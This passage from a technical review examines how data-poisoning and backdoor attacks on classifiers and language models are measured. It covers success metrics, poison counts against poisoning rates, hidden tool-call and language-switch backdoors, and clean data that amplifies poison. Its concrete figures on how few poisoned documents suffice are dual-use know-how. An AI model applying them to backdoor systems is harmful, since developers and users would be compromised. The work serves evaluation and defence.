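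Souly and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check that the harmful answers in their training data were compliant. Their models therefore learned from answers that the same judge had already approved, so any systematic errors in its judgement would affect both the training data and the results. This probably matters little when the judge only has to decide whether the model refused, but human ratings of a sample of the answers would be a more independent check.

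### How many names count as a hit?

String matching gets more complicated when the attacker wants to change an opinion. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned "student" models on short answers from a "teacher" model that had been told to love a particular target, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. They removed answers that referred to the target before training, but many students still came to favour it. The main experiments have no trigger and no single target input, so neither classification formula applies directly.

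Draganov and colleagues instead ask roughly 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite religion" and measure *specific mentions*, the share of answers that name the target. *Neighbourhood mentions* also include answers with a few related names, so for Catholicism, any answer containing "christian" or "orthodox" counts. The table gives averages over four student models, all trained on data from the same teacher, Gemma-3.

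| Target | Also accepted in the wider count | Specific mentions | Neighbourhood mentions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Catholicism | Christianity, Orthodoxy | 62.5% | 86.5% |
| Ronald Reagan | Bush, Coolidge | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Joseph Stalin | Lenin, Putin, Khrushchev | 25.3% | 44.5% |
| United Kingdom | Ireland | 33.5% | 39.5% |

Across all 16 combinations of target and student, the wider count raises the average from 51% to 63%. The difference is much bigger in some cases. OLMo-2, one of the students, named Catholicism in 42% of its answers but had a neighbourhood rate of 92%, so about half of its answers seem to have named Christianity in general or another branch of it. The attack mostly failed if the attacker wanted to promote Catholicism specifically, but it almost always worked if the aim was to make the model speak well of Christianity.

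The wider count also needs its own baseline. When OLMo-2 was trained on unpoisoned answers from another teacher, GPT-4.1, it never named Catholicism, but 12% of its answers counted as neighbourhood mentions. The matching rule is also crude, because it would count "Orthodox Judaism" as a neighbour of Catholicism.

Some of the published pairs of rates must come from different sets of answers, presumably because the researchers asked the model the questions again. GPT-4.1 Mini has a specific rate of 76% for Reagan but a neighbourhood rate of only 70%, although every answer that names Reagan also passes the wider test. With 50 questions, each of these rates has a standard error of 6 or 7 percentage points, so small differences between them mean little. Calculating both rates from the same answers would have avoided this problem with no extra work.

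A model that answered "Reagan" to every question would get a perfect score on both measures without having any preference for him. To detect this, Draganov and colleagues also count *negative mentions*, the share of answers that name the target when the researchers ask the model for its *least* favourite president, religion and so on. For Reagan, this share stayed at 10% or less in all the student models.

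Negative mentions can also show an effect that looks smaller in the other counts. GPT-4.1 named Stalin as its least favourite leader in 36% of answers after training on unpoisoned data, and in none after training on the poisoned data. Its specific mentions of Stalin as a favourite rose only from 0 to 16%. The reported percentages suggest that there were only about 11 negative questions about Stalin, so the fall from 36% to zero probably amounts to four answers.

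### Triggers that are almost right

Tests without any trigger may miss a backdoor that also responds to phrases resembling the trigger. Souly and colleagues therefore measure *near-trigger accuracy*, the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally:

$$\mathrm{NTA}=1-\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}F\big(y,\,f_{\theta'}(\tilde\tau(x))\big),$$

where $\tilde\tau$ adds the wrong trigger and $F$ is 1 if the backdoor behaviour appears and 0 if it does not. The attacker wants this number to be high, since people are more likely to stumble on a backdoor that many phrases can set off. A model with no backdoor at all also scores 100%, so near-trigger accuracy is only informative alongside the success rate. The 2017 backdoor study that tried triggers made with the wrong key was testing for much the same thing in face recognition.

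Testing prompts with a wrong trigger can reveal errors that testing only prompts without a trigger would miss. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on a few batches of purely poisoned text, the model switched language on some prompts with a wrong trigger, but its switching on prompts without a trigger never increased. Near-trigger accuracy returned almost to 100% as training continued on clean text.

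Which triggers count as "wrong" depends on the attacker's plan. One of the triggers that Hu and colleagues tested is any file path containing the name of a particular company. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the attack on their largest model succeeded 92.0% of the time with paths that were not in its training data and 92.2% of the time with paths that were. This attack was meant to work with any such path, but an attacker who wanted a single secret password would consider the same result a serious lack of precision.

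Draganov and colleagues' trigger experiments fall in between. The team trained models to favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Phrases about the United States also produced more Catholic answers than unrelated words such as "jazz", but fewer than phrases about Reagan. Near-trigger accuracy would therefore be lower with "the United States" as the wrong trigger than with "jazz", so two studies can only compare this measure if their wrong triggers are about equally close to the real ones.

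### One attempt or 32

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of about 1,000 test prompts and reported two success rates. *Pass@1* is the share of all answers that contain the malicious command. *Pass@32* is the share of prompts with at least one such answer.

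Pass@1 and Pass@32 can differ widely. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the final rates were 50.9% and 92.7%, respectively. The "roughly 92%" in the paper's summary is therefore the rate for 32 attempts and isn't comparable to another study's rate for single answers.

Repeated attempts make the biggest difference when the chance of success is small. If each attempt has a 2% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 32 fail is $0.98^{32}$, so the chance of at least one success is

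$$1-0.98^{32}\approx 0.476,$$

or about 48%. In practice, the rate over 32 attempts is often much lower than this calculation suggests. One of Hu and colleagues' models, which had a rare string of characters as its trigger, succeeded in 3.96% of single attempts. With independent attempts, Pass@32 would have been about 73%. It was 20.0%.

Prompts differ in difficulty, just as the targets of single-target attacks do, so further attempts on a favourable prompt mostly repeat the same success. These repeats raise Pass@1 but add nothing to Pass@32. If $q$ is the chance of success on a given prompt, then

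$$\text{Pass@32}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-q)^{32}\big]\;\le\;1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[q]\big)^{32},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. The two sides are equal only if every prompt has the same $q$. Suppose that the backdoor worked in about a fifth of attempts on one prompt in five, and never on the rest. Pass@1 would then be about 4% and Pass@32 about 20%, almost exactly the reported figures. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts.

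Hu and colleagues defend Pass@32 by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is a good reason to count repeated attempts, but different users are unlikely to send the same request 32 times. If the 32 attempts used different prompts, chosen at random from the test set, the chance of at least one success would be about 73%, because an unfavourable prompt would affect only one attempt. Pass@32 can therefore understate the chance of success for an attacker with many victims, and it greatly overstates the risk to one user making one request. Hu and colleagues publish both rates, so readers can work out either risk.

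Controls need the same number of attempts as the attack. On versions of the tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents wrote the command in at most 0.06% of individual answers, but for up to 1.0% of prompts, at least one of 32 answers contained it. Models trained without poison never wrote it. Pass@32 also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of zero, a model gives essentially the same answer every time, so Pass@32 would be no higher than Pass@1.

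The stage of training at which researchers run the test can change the result even more than the number of attempts. Hu and colleagues tested their models after pretraining and after each of three further stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. All three used clean data. These are the averages over three training runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document:

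| Trigger and measure | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| File path, Pass@1 | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| File path, Pass@32 | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string, Pass@1 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Rare string, Pass@32 | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The attack looked much stronger after clean fine-tuning, probably because a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the chat format of the test requests and so rarely writes commands of any kind. The backdoor was presumably already present, but the test could not detect it. The results are also averages over runs that differed widely, particularly at the first stage, where Pass@32 for the file-path trigger ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%.

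### Would a common set of measures help?

Fendley and colleagues proposed their measures because they found the field's terms inconsistent. "Stealthiness", for example, meant that poisoned examples were hard to detect in one paper and that there were few of them in another. Besides the success rate, they propose to report:

- clean performance, which extends clean accuracy to tasks other than classification
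- efficiency, or how success and clean performance change with the poisoning rate
- persistence, the success rate after a later change to the model, such as fine-tuning or a defence
- the extent to which people would agree with the labels of the poisoned examples
- input stealthiness and model stealthiness, or how natural the poisoned inputs look and how well the poisoned model escapes detection

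Some of the formulas need correcting. The one for "human label disagreement" adds 1 whenever a poisoned label matches the human one, so it measures agreement. It also gives a total rather than a share, so it grows with the number of poisoned examples. The persistence formula gives only the success rate after the change. For Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger, it would give 92.0% after fine-tuning and leave out the earlier rate of 30.2%.

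The larger difficulty is that the attacker, or in practice the researcher, supplies $F$. Two papers can therefore use the same formula for the success rate and still measure different things, as with the 42% and 92% for OLMo-2. Fractional scores are also ambiguous. Fendley and colleagues let them express either uncertainty about whether the attack worked or the strength of its effect, so an average of 0.3 could mean that 30% of the answers were extremely toxic or that all of them were mildly toxic. The formula also assumes one output per input, so it doesn't cover Pass@32, and near-trigger accuracy is not on the list.

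So the proposed measures would make it easier to see what a study has left out, but they would not be enough to make success rates comparable between studies. The studies would also need to use the same test for success, similar prompts, the same number of attempts, the same temperature, and models at the same stage of training. If a judge model decides whether an attack succeeded, the studies would need to use the same judge with the same instructions.

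Souly and colleagues suggest a narrower solution, using the switch from English to German as a standard benchmark. Everyone could then apply nearly the same $F$, and differences between results would depend more on the attacks and models. However, this benchmark would cover only one, fairly harmless behaviour. Hu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it would predict results for other behaviours, since the same command was far easier to trigger with a file path than with a rare string, even in models of the same size with the same share of poisoned data.

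## How is the attacker's budget counted, and is a percentage enough?

Most papers give the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training set. A percentage alone is not enough to compare two attacks, because 1% can mean five poisoned examples or several thousand, and in many experiments the number of poisoned examples predicts success better than the percentage does. The number can also be misleading, because in some recent experiments poisoned examples that had no effect on their own planted a backdoor once the researchers added clean data.

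### What a budget can limit

If an attacker poisons $m$ of the $n$ examples in a training set, the poison count is $m$ and the poisoning rate is $\rho = m/n$. Papers use these limits and several others:

| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | The poisoned share of the training set | 1% of the images |
| Poison count | The number of poisoned examples | 250 documents |
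| Size of the change | How far an altered input may differ from the original | Each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move by at most 8 |
| Labels flipped | The number of labels the attacker may change | 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 |
| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the victim's model and training | White-box or black-box |

In label poisoning, the poison count is the number of labels flipped. For attacks that alter inputs, the count leaves out other factors that affect success, such as how much each input is changed. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the feature collision attack with 50 poisoned images, it succeeded 92% of the time with no firm limit on the size of the change. With the limit in the table, it succeeded 7% of the time, and in a separate test against a network design the attacker had not planned for, it succeeded 4% of the time.

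The attacker's position also affects which poisoning rates are plausible. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most studies assume an outsider, who has to keep the rate low, at 5% or less, to escape the developer's notice. A dishonest developer who plants a backdoor in their own model can poison all of the data.

A percentage is also ambiguous unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. In some experiments described below, the attacker replaces 300 of the 2,048 tokens in each poisoned passage, so poisoning half of the passages poisons only about 7% of the tokens. Similarly, an attacker who poisons 500 CIFAR-10 training images from a single class has poisoned 1% of the training set but 10% of that class.

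### The same 1% at different dataset sizes

In the benchmark that Schwarzschild and colleagues built, 1% means 25 poisoned images out of 2,500 when the victim adapts a pre-trained network, and 500 out of 50,000 when the victim trains from scratch. To find out whether such differences matter, they held the rate at 1% and enlarged the dataset from 500 images to 50,000. Each attack otherwise kept its original setup. These are the success rates in per cent, with standard errors of about 4 to 7 points:

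| Poisons / training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 / 500 | 46 | 100 | 6 | 26 |
| 25 / 2,500 | 67 | 98 | 2 | 43 |
| 100 / 10,000 | 72 | 82 | 4 | 55 |
| 200 / 20,000 | 76 | 76 | 4 | 56 |
| 300 / 30,000 | 72 | 55 | 30 | 59 |
| 400 / 40,000 | 80 | 43 | 68 | 62 |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78 | 26 | 92 | 53 |

The attacks show no consistent trend as the dataset grows. Convex polytope is the best attack on the smallest dataset and the worst on the largest, and the reverse is true of the clean-label backdoor. A paper that tested both at 1% could therefore have ranked either one higher, depending on the size of the dataset it chose. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that the percentage "is not a useful metric for comparisons".

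When the test was repeated with all four attacks in one shared setup, success rates were much lower and again followed no common pattern. The success rate of convex polytope rose from 19% with 5 poisons to 33% with 25, then fell to 4% with 500.

These results don't show that the count is the right measure instead. Convex polytope became weaker as the attacker went from 5 poisons to 500, which should not have happened if success depended only on the count. The extra clean images probably diluted its effect, although it may also be harder to make 500 poisons work together than 5. The clean-label backdoor did almost nothing with up to 200 poisons, so it looks more like an attack that needs a minimum number.

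The number of poisons and the size of the dataset grew together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Separating them requires holding the number of poisons fixed and changing only the amount of clean data. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) did this for models that learn to match images with captions. The success rate stayed almost constant as the researchers shrank a training set of three million examples. The one significant change came with the smallest number of poisons, 75, in sets of over a million.

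### 250 documents, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues ran the same kind of test on language models, at a much larger scale. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and repeated the training with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

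Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack is meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. It worked at every model size with 250 and with 500 poisoned documents, but did not work with 100.

The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens and the smallest, in its standard version, on 12 billion:

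$$\frac{420{,}000}{260\times 10^{9}}\approx 0.00016\%,\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{12\times 10^{9}}\approx 0.0035\% .$$

The poisoning rate was about 22 times lower for the largest model, yet the attack was similarly effective. Earlier work on pretraining assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of this length, so the assumption makes the attack seem far less practical than it is.

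The larger models were also trained on more text. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, and this could have offset the dilution by clean text. The versions with half and twice the text are a more direct test, because they change the amount of data without changing the model. The attack was about equally effective in these versions too, but they cover only a fourfold range of dataset sizes and only the two smaller models.

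To test the switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from midway through its original run. A model updates its parameters after each batch of training examples. They poisoned 10, 25 or 50% of the passages in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch. Success depended mostly on how many poisoned passages the model had trained on, regardless of the overall poisoning rate.

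The exception was that poison was less efficient when concentrated in few batches. With 1,024 passages per batch, training on 1,024 poisoned passages takes about ten updates at a density of 10%, but only two at 50%. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of updates in a row, so concentrated poison is partly wasted. An attacker who scatters documents across the web is unlikely to have this problem.

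### Fine-tuning, and what later clean training removes

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and the switch to German, the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. That range is 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05 to 0.09% of the largest.

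To describe the trend, they fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-Turbo results:

$$\mathrm{ASR}\approx\Big(\frac{2}{n}\Big)^{b^{m}},\qquad b\approx 0.9 .$$

Solving it for the number of poisons gives

$$m\approx\frac{1}{\ln(1/b)}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(n/2)}{\ln(1/\mathrm{ASR})}\right).$$

The dataset size appears inside two logarithms, so it has very little effect on the number of poisons required. For a success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises that number by about 17%, whatever the value of $b$. The absolute numbers are less reliable. With $b$ at exactly 0.9, the formula gives 32 and 37 poisons, well below the measured 50 to 90, probably because the published value of $b$ is rounded. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit the same data, so this one should not be used far outside the range they tested.

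The training settings mattered more than the clean data. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes with each update, by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Spreading the poison evenly through training worked best for Llama, and placing it all at the end was ineffective if the learning rate had fallen by then.

Clean data that comes after the poison has a much larger effect than clean data mixed in with it. With Llama, about 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the success rate almost to zero. The Pythia backdoors faded slowly over at least 1,700 further updates on clean text. All of them started with success rates close to 100%, but how quickly they faded depended on how the poison had been mixed in.

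Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour removed it faster. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5-Turbo models with 90 or 180 examples, then fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English. After 100 of these fine-tuning examples, the attack success rate fell below 30%. A similar procedure brought it close to zero for Pythia. The number of poisoned examples is therefore a good guide to whether a backdoor forms, but a poor guide to whether it survives the rest of training.

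### The count depends on the attack

The finding that dataset size has little effect does not mean that about 250 poisoned examples are enough for any attack. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to make hidden calls to software tools. It varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. It showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by poisoning rate.

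This supports counting poisoned examples rather than measuring their share, but the required count is more than ten times what GPT-3.5-Turbo needed to switch language. It is also a weaker test of dilution than the one with GPT-3.5-Turbo, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model began to make the hidden calls without the trigger. Near the minimum number of poisoned examples needed, the outcome depended on the training seed.

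Hu and colleagues likewise found that when they cut the poison in their pretraining data to 0.01% or 0.0005%, their agents wrote the malicious command for at most 1.4% of prompts after the last stage of training. These studies differ in their models, their training methods and the difficulty of the behaviour, so they can't show which difference matters most, but they do show that a count from one attack is not a safe estimate for another.

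The same number of poisoned examples at the same rate can have very different effects. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a rate of 1% meant 100, 133 or 200 poisoned examples, depending on the task. On the task with 100, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time in two scenarios. In three others, it succeeded less than 8% of the time, even after the researchers doubled the rate. The training data in those three consisted of repeats or paraphrases of a smaller set of test questions. This may be part of the reason, since a model probably learns less from a hundred near-copies of a few examples than from a hundred different ones.

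### When clean data strengthens the attack

In all these experiments, adding clean data either weakened the attack or made little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found an attack that needed added clean data to work. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these examples and asked it ordinary questions such as "Tell me a short story."

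When all of the training lists were poisoned, the copy never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, which lowered the poisoning rate from 100% to 4.8% but left the poison count unchanged. With these lists added, 72.0% of the answers to prompts mentioning Michael were in German, and none of the answers to other prompts were.

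The larger dataset also meant more training, so they checked whether that explained the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the full mixture still gave 0%. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones never gave more than 4.0%.

They also fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied only the poisoned share. The success rate was zero when all the lists were clean, rose to 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and fell back to zero when all were poisoned. The height and position of this peak are uncertain, because in a second set of runs the rate at 30% was only 36.7% and the highest average came at 35%.

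**Why contrast helps.** Clarke and colleagues explain the effect by an ambiguity in the poisoned data. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German, and it tends to attach German to the task. An ordinary question doesn't involve number lists, so nothing happens. The clean lists contain the task without any trace of German, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this in a simple regression model, which predicts that the share of the trait the student picks up is

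$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{m}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}} .$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely they resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisons alone give a share of 3%, and adding 100,000 perfectly matching clean examples raises it to 76%. With $m$ poisons, $L$ cannot exceed $1/(1+c/m)$, however much clean data is added.

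The formula also predicts that clean data of another kind ($q=0$) will not help the attack, and Clarke and colleagues' result for the number lists agrees. When they replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared. This may partly explain why adding clean data made so little difference to Souly and colleagues' Llama backdoor. Their training set already contained the useful contrast, since for every harmful request with the trigger it included one without the trigger that the model refused. The clean data they added was of a different kind.

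**A minimum count.** Clean data was not enough without a certain number of poisons. With 100,000 clean lists, the share of German answers at the end of training was:

| Poisoned lists | German answers |
|---:|---:|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

Each figure averages three runs. The boundary is less precise than it looks, because three more runs with 500 poisoned lists peaked at 30%, 0% and 0%. The regression model does not reproduce such a sharp boundary either, since with the constants above it would still allow a share of up to 21% at 400 poisons.

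The minimum also seems to depend on the batch size. A batch of $B$ examples contains $B\rho$ poisoned ones on average. Clarke and colleagues mixed 500 poisoned lists into 100,000 clean ones and changed only $B$, with three runs at each size. With batches of 16, 32 or 64, which held at most 0.32 poisoned lists on average, no run produced a German answer, although these models made more updates. At 128 (0.64 per batch), one of the three runs learned anything. At 256 (1.27 per batch), two runs reached 24% and the third reached 2%.

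The poisoning rate still matters because of the dependence on batch size: adding clean data lowers $B\rho$ even when the number of poisons is fixed. With 500 poisons and batches of 128, the highest attack success rates were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000.

An attack doesn't always need one poisoned example per batch, though. With 1,500 poisons, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42 and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists, when fewer than half of the batches can have contained any poison. The number per batch seems to matter mainly when the total number of poisons is close to the minimum. Souly and colleagues found that too much poison in a batch can also be a problem, but at densities of over a hundred poisoned passages per batch.

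Hiding German in lists of numbers is an unusual way to poison a model, so Clarke and colleagues also tried a small image classifier to see how general the result is. They took 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, added a white patch to each and labelled them "7". With these poisons, the classifier labelled 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7". When they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, that rose to 60.5%. In this experiment, every run had the same number of training steps.

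On patched test images of the poisoned digits, 0 to 4, the attack almost always worked with or without the extra data. The clean examples therefore taught the classifier to apply the trigger to new classes. Testing only the poisoned classes would have hidden this effect, which was a sixfold increase on the other digits.

The other experiments used two small language models, nearly always trained with LoRA adapters, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. With enough poison, the attack also worked without clean data. Gemma-3-4b-it, the other model, began to answer Michael in German when trained on about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. The practical risk is that someone tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone, sees no effect, and then mixes it into a larger dataset where it does have one.

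### When should the rate matter, and when the count?

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, give a mathematical account of how the count and the percentage of poisoned examples can switch in importance. They measured how much poisoned pretraining data raises a model's perplexity on clean text, which is closer to the goal of an availability attack, and did not study backdoors. In their experiments, this damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoning rate $\rho$, $C\rho^{a}$, where the exponent $a$ was usually not a whole number.

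That is surprising, because a simple argument gives $a=2$. A small amount of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to $\rho$. The unpoisoned model is at a smooth minimum of the error, and near that minimum the error grows with the square of the distance moved.

To see what could change this, they solved a simplified model exactly. It has to estimate $d$ separate quantities, and each training example gives information about just one of them, chosen at random. On average, each quantity therefore gets $m/d$ poisoned examples and $(n-m)/d$ clean ones. A cap $\tau$ limits how much influence an extreme example can have. There are two cases:

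- **Little clean data per quantity.** A single poisoned example can outweigh the few clean ones and shift the estimate by about $\tau$. Most quantities get no poison and are unharmed. The share that gets some is about $m/d$, so the average squared error is proportional to $(m/d)\,\tau^2$.
- **Plenty of clean data per quantity.** Every quantity gets some poison, but the clean examples dilute it. Each estimate shifts by about $\rho\tau$, and the squared error is proportional to $\rho^2\tau^2$.

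The ratio $m/d$ does not include the dataset size, so when there is little clean data, the damage depends on the number of poisoned examples. It depends on the poisoning rate when clean data is plentiful.

A low cap blocks poison but also discards useful information in rare, extreme clean examples. When Halder and colleagues chose the best cap for each poisoning rate $\rho$, the damage grew as $\rho^{q_*/(q_*+2)}$ with little clean data per quantity and as $\rho^{2-2/q_*}$ with plenty. A smaller $q_*$ means that extreme examples are more common. For $q_*=2$, the damage grows as $\sqrt{\rho}$ and $\rho$ respectively, so cutting the poisoning rate to a quarter would halve the damage with little clean data and quarter it with plenty.

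A rare trigger is analogous to a quantity with almost no clean data. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of that text does not contradict the poison, and the attack's success should depend on the number of poisoned examples, as it did for Souly and colleagues. General accuracy relies on patterns that the clean data covers thoroughly, so an availability attack should depend more on the poisoning rate. This is only an analogy, however, and Halder and colleagues, who used higher poisoning rates than most backdoor studies, warn that their result for language models may not hold at very low rates. In their model, clean data also only dilutes the poison, so the model cannot explain what Clarke and colleagues found.

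### Poison that never reaches the model

The counts above cover examples the model trained on, but attackers control only what they submit, and the developer may filter some of it out. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, studied this filtering for models that predict the properties of molecules. Many earlier attacks add a trigger by attaching extra atoms to a molecule's graph without checking that the result is chemically possible. Standard chemistry software would reject such a record before training.

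They therefore distinguish the nominal poisoning rate $\alpha$, the share of the raw records that the attacker tries to poison, from the effective poisoning rate (EPR):

$$\mathrm{EPR}=\frac{\text{poisoned records admitted to training}}{\text{poisoned records submitted}} .$$

The name is a little confusing, because EPR is a share of the attacker's submissions and not of the training set. If all the clean records pass the filter, the poisoning rate in the data that the model trains on is

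$$\rho=\frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{EPR}}{1-\alpha+\alpha\,\mathrm{EPR}} .$$

Suppose an attacker poisons 500 of 10,000 records, and 200 of the 500 pass while the other 300 are removed. The nominal rate is 5% and the EPR is 40%, but the model trains on 200 poisoned records out of 9,700, or 2.1%. A paper that reports only one of these figures should make clear which one.

Nguyen and colleagues also applied the same filter to the test inputs and counted a triggered molecule that it rejected as a failed attack. Existing attacks had much lower success rates under these rules. Part of the drop came from test inputs that never reached the model, so it does not necessarily mean the poisoning was weaker. Nguyen and colleagues then designed an attack that uses only chemically valid triggers. All of its poisoned records passed the filter and its success rate remained high, so this kind of filter mainly stops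 attackers who have not prepared for it.

The same arithmetic applies to text. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were all in the training data. If a developer's quality filters and removal of duplicates let through 40% of an attacker's documents, the attacker would have to publish 625 to get 250 into the dataset.

### What does one poisoned example cost?

Two attacks may take very different amounts of work even when they use the same number of poisons and every poison reaches the training set. An attacker can flip a CIFAR-10 label by overwriting one byte. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran up to 1,200 optimisation steps on a neural network to alter an image for the feature collision attack, and up to 4,000 for convex polytope. Both of these attacks also require a network that resembles the victim's.

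An attacker can tailor one altered image to a particular target much more closely than one flipped label, because the image offers far more choices. A flipped label can take one of nine wrong values. An image has 3,072 colour values, and if each may move by up to 8 in either direction, most of them have 17 possible settings.

Choosing which label to flip may take much more computation than flipping it. The greedy search by Paudice and colleagues needed about 90 training runs for each label it picked, while random flips need no search. Two label-poisoning attacks at the same rate can therefore differ in effort as much as flipping a label differs from altering an image.

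The price also depends on what the attacker has access to. The expired domains that Carlini and colleagues priced cost 0.15 cents per image, but buying them would not have let an attacker change the captions. A crowd worker can change labels for free but cannot change images. Because there is no fixed ratio between the cost of changing an image and the cost of changing a label, comparing the attacks at 1% each shows which does more with the same number of examples, not which is easier to carry out.

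A percentage is the right measure for one purpose, which is working out whether a random inspection would find the poison. If a reviewer checks $k$ examples and recognises every poisoned one, the chance of finding at least one is about

$$1-(1-\rho)^k .$$

If 1% of examples are poisoned, checking 100 at random gives a 63% chance of finding at least one poisoned example. The largest model's training data contained 250 poisoned documents. If clean documents are about as long as poisoned ones, checking 100,000 documents at random would give only about a 15% chance of finding one of them.

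## How do label-only attacks compare with attacks that alter the inputs?

Which kind of attack works better depends on the attacker's goal. When researchers tested both kinds with the same budget and against the same defences, altered inputs lowered a model's accuracy far more than wrong labels did. For planting a backdoor, wrong labels can be nearly as effective as patched images, at least with some triggers. For making a model misclassify a single chosen input, wrong labels are the easiest method, but published success rates are mostly for attackers who cannot use wrong labels.

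### Random flips and chosen flips

The simplest availability attack gives random wrong labels to randomly chosen training examples. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tested this attack on 8,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. With 20% of the labels flipped, logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, lost 7.05 points of accuracy. A random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote, lost only 0.75 points, probably because the wrong labels affect each tree differently, so the trees' errors mostly cancel out in the vote.

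Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which deep networks fitted completely random labels with no training errors, then failed on test data. A low training error is therefore no evidence that the labels are correct. A victim may notice flipped labels only from poor test results, after paying for the whole training run.

An attacker who knows something about the model can do more damage by choosing which labels to flip. Goldblum and colleagues trace this idea to a 2011 attack on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, in which chosen flips harmed even learners designed to be robust. The greedy search by Paudice and colleagues finds such flips by trial and error. For logistic regression, the formula for the gradient, the direction in which the training loss rises fastest, shows directly what a flip does. With two classes numbered 0 and 1, it is

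$$\nabla L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)\,x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is an input written as a list of numbers, $y_i$ is its label, $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to class 1, and $N$ is the number of examples. Each training step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. Suppose the model gives an example of class 1 a probability of 0.9. With the correct label, the example adds $-0.1\,x_i$ to the sum. With the flipped label it adds $0.9\,x_i$, so it pulls nine times as hard in the opposite direction.

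The difference between the two terms is $x_i$, whatever the model predicts. Flipping labels can therefore change the gradient only by adding or subtracting inputs already in the training set. An attacker who writes new inputs can also choose $x_i$, which allows larger changes in many more directions.

### Imitating a gradient attack with labels

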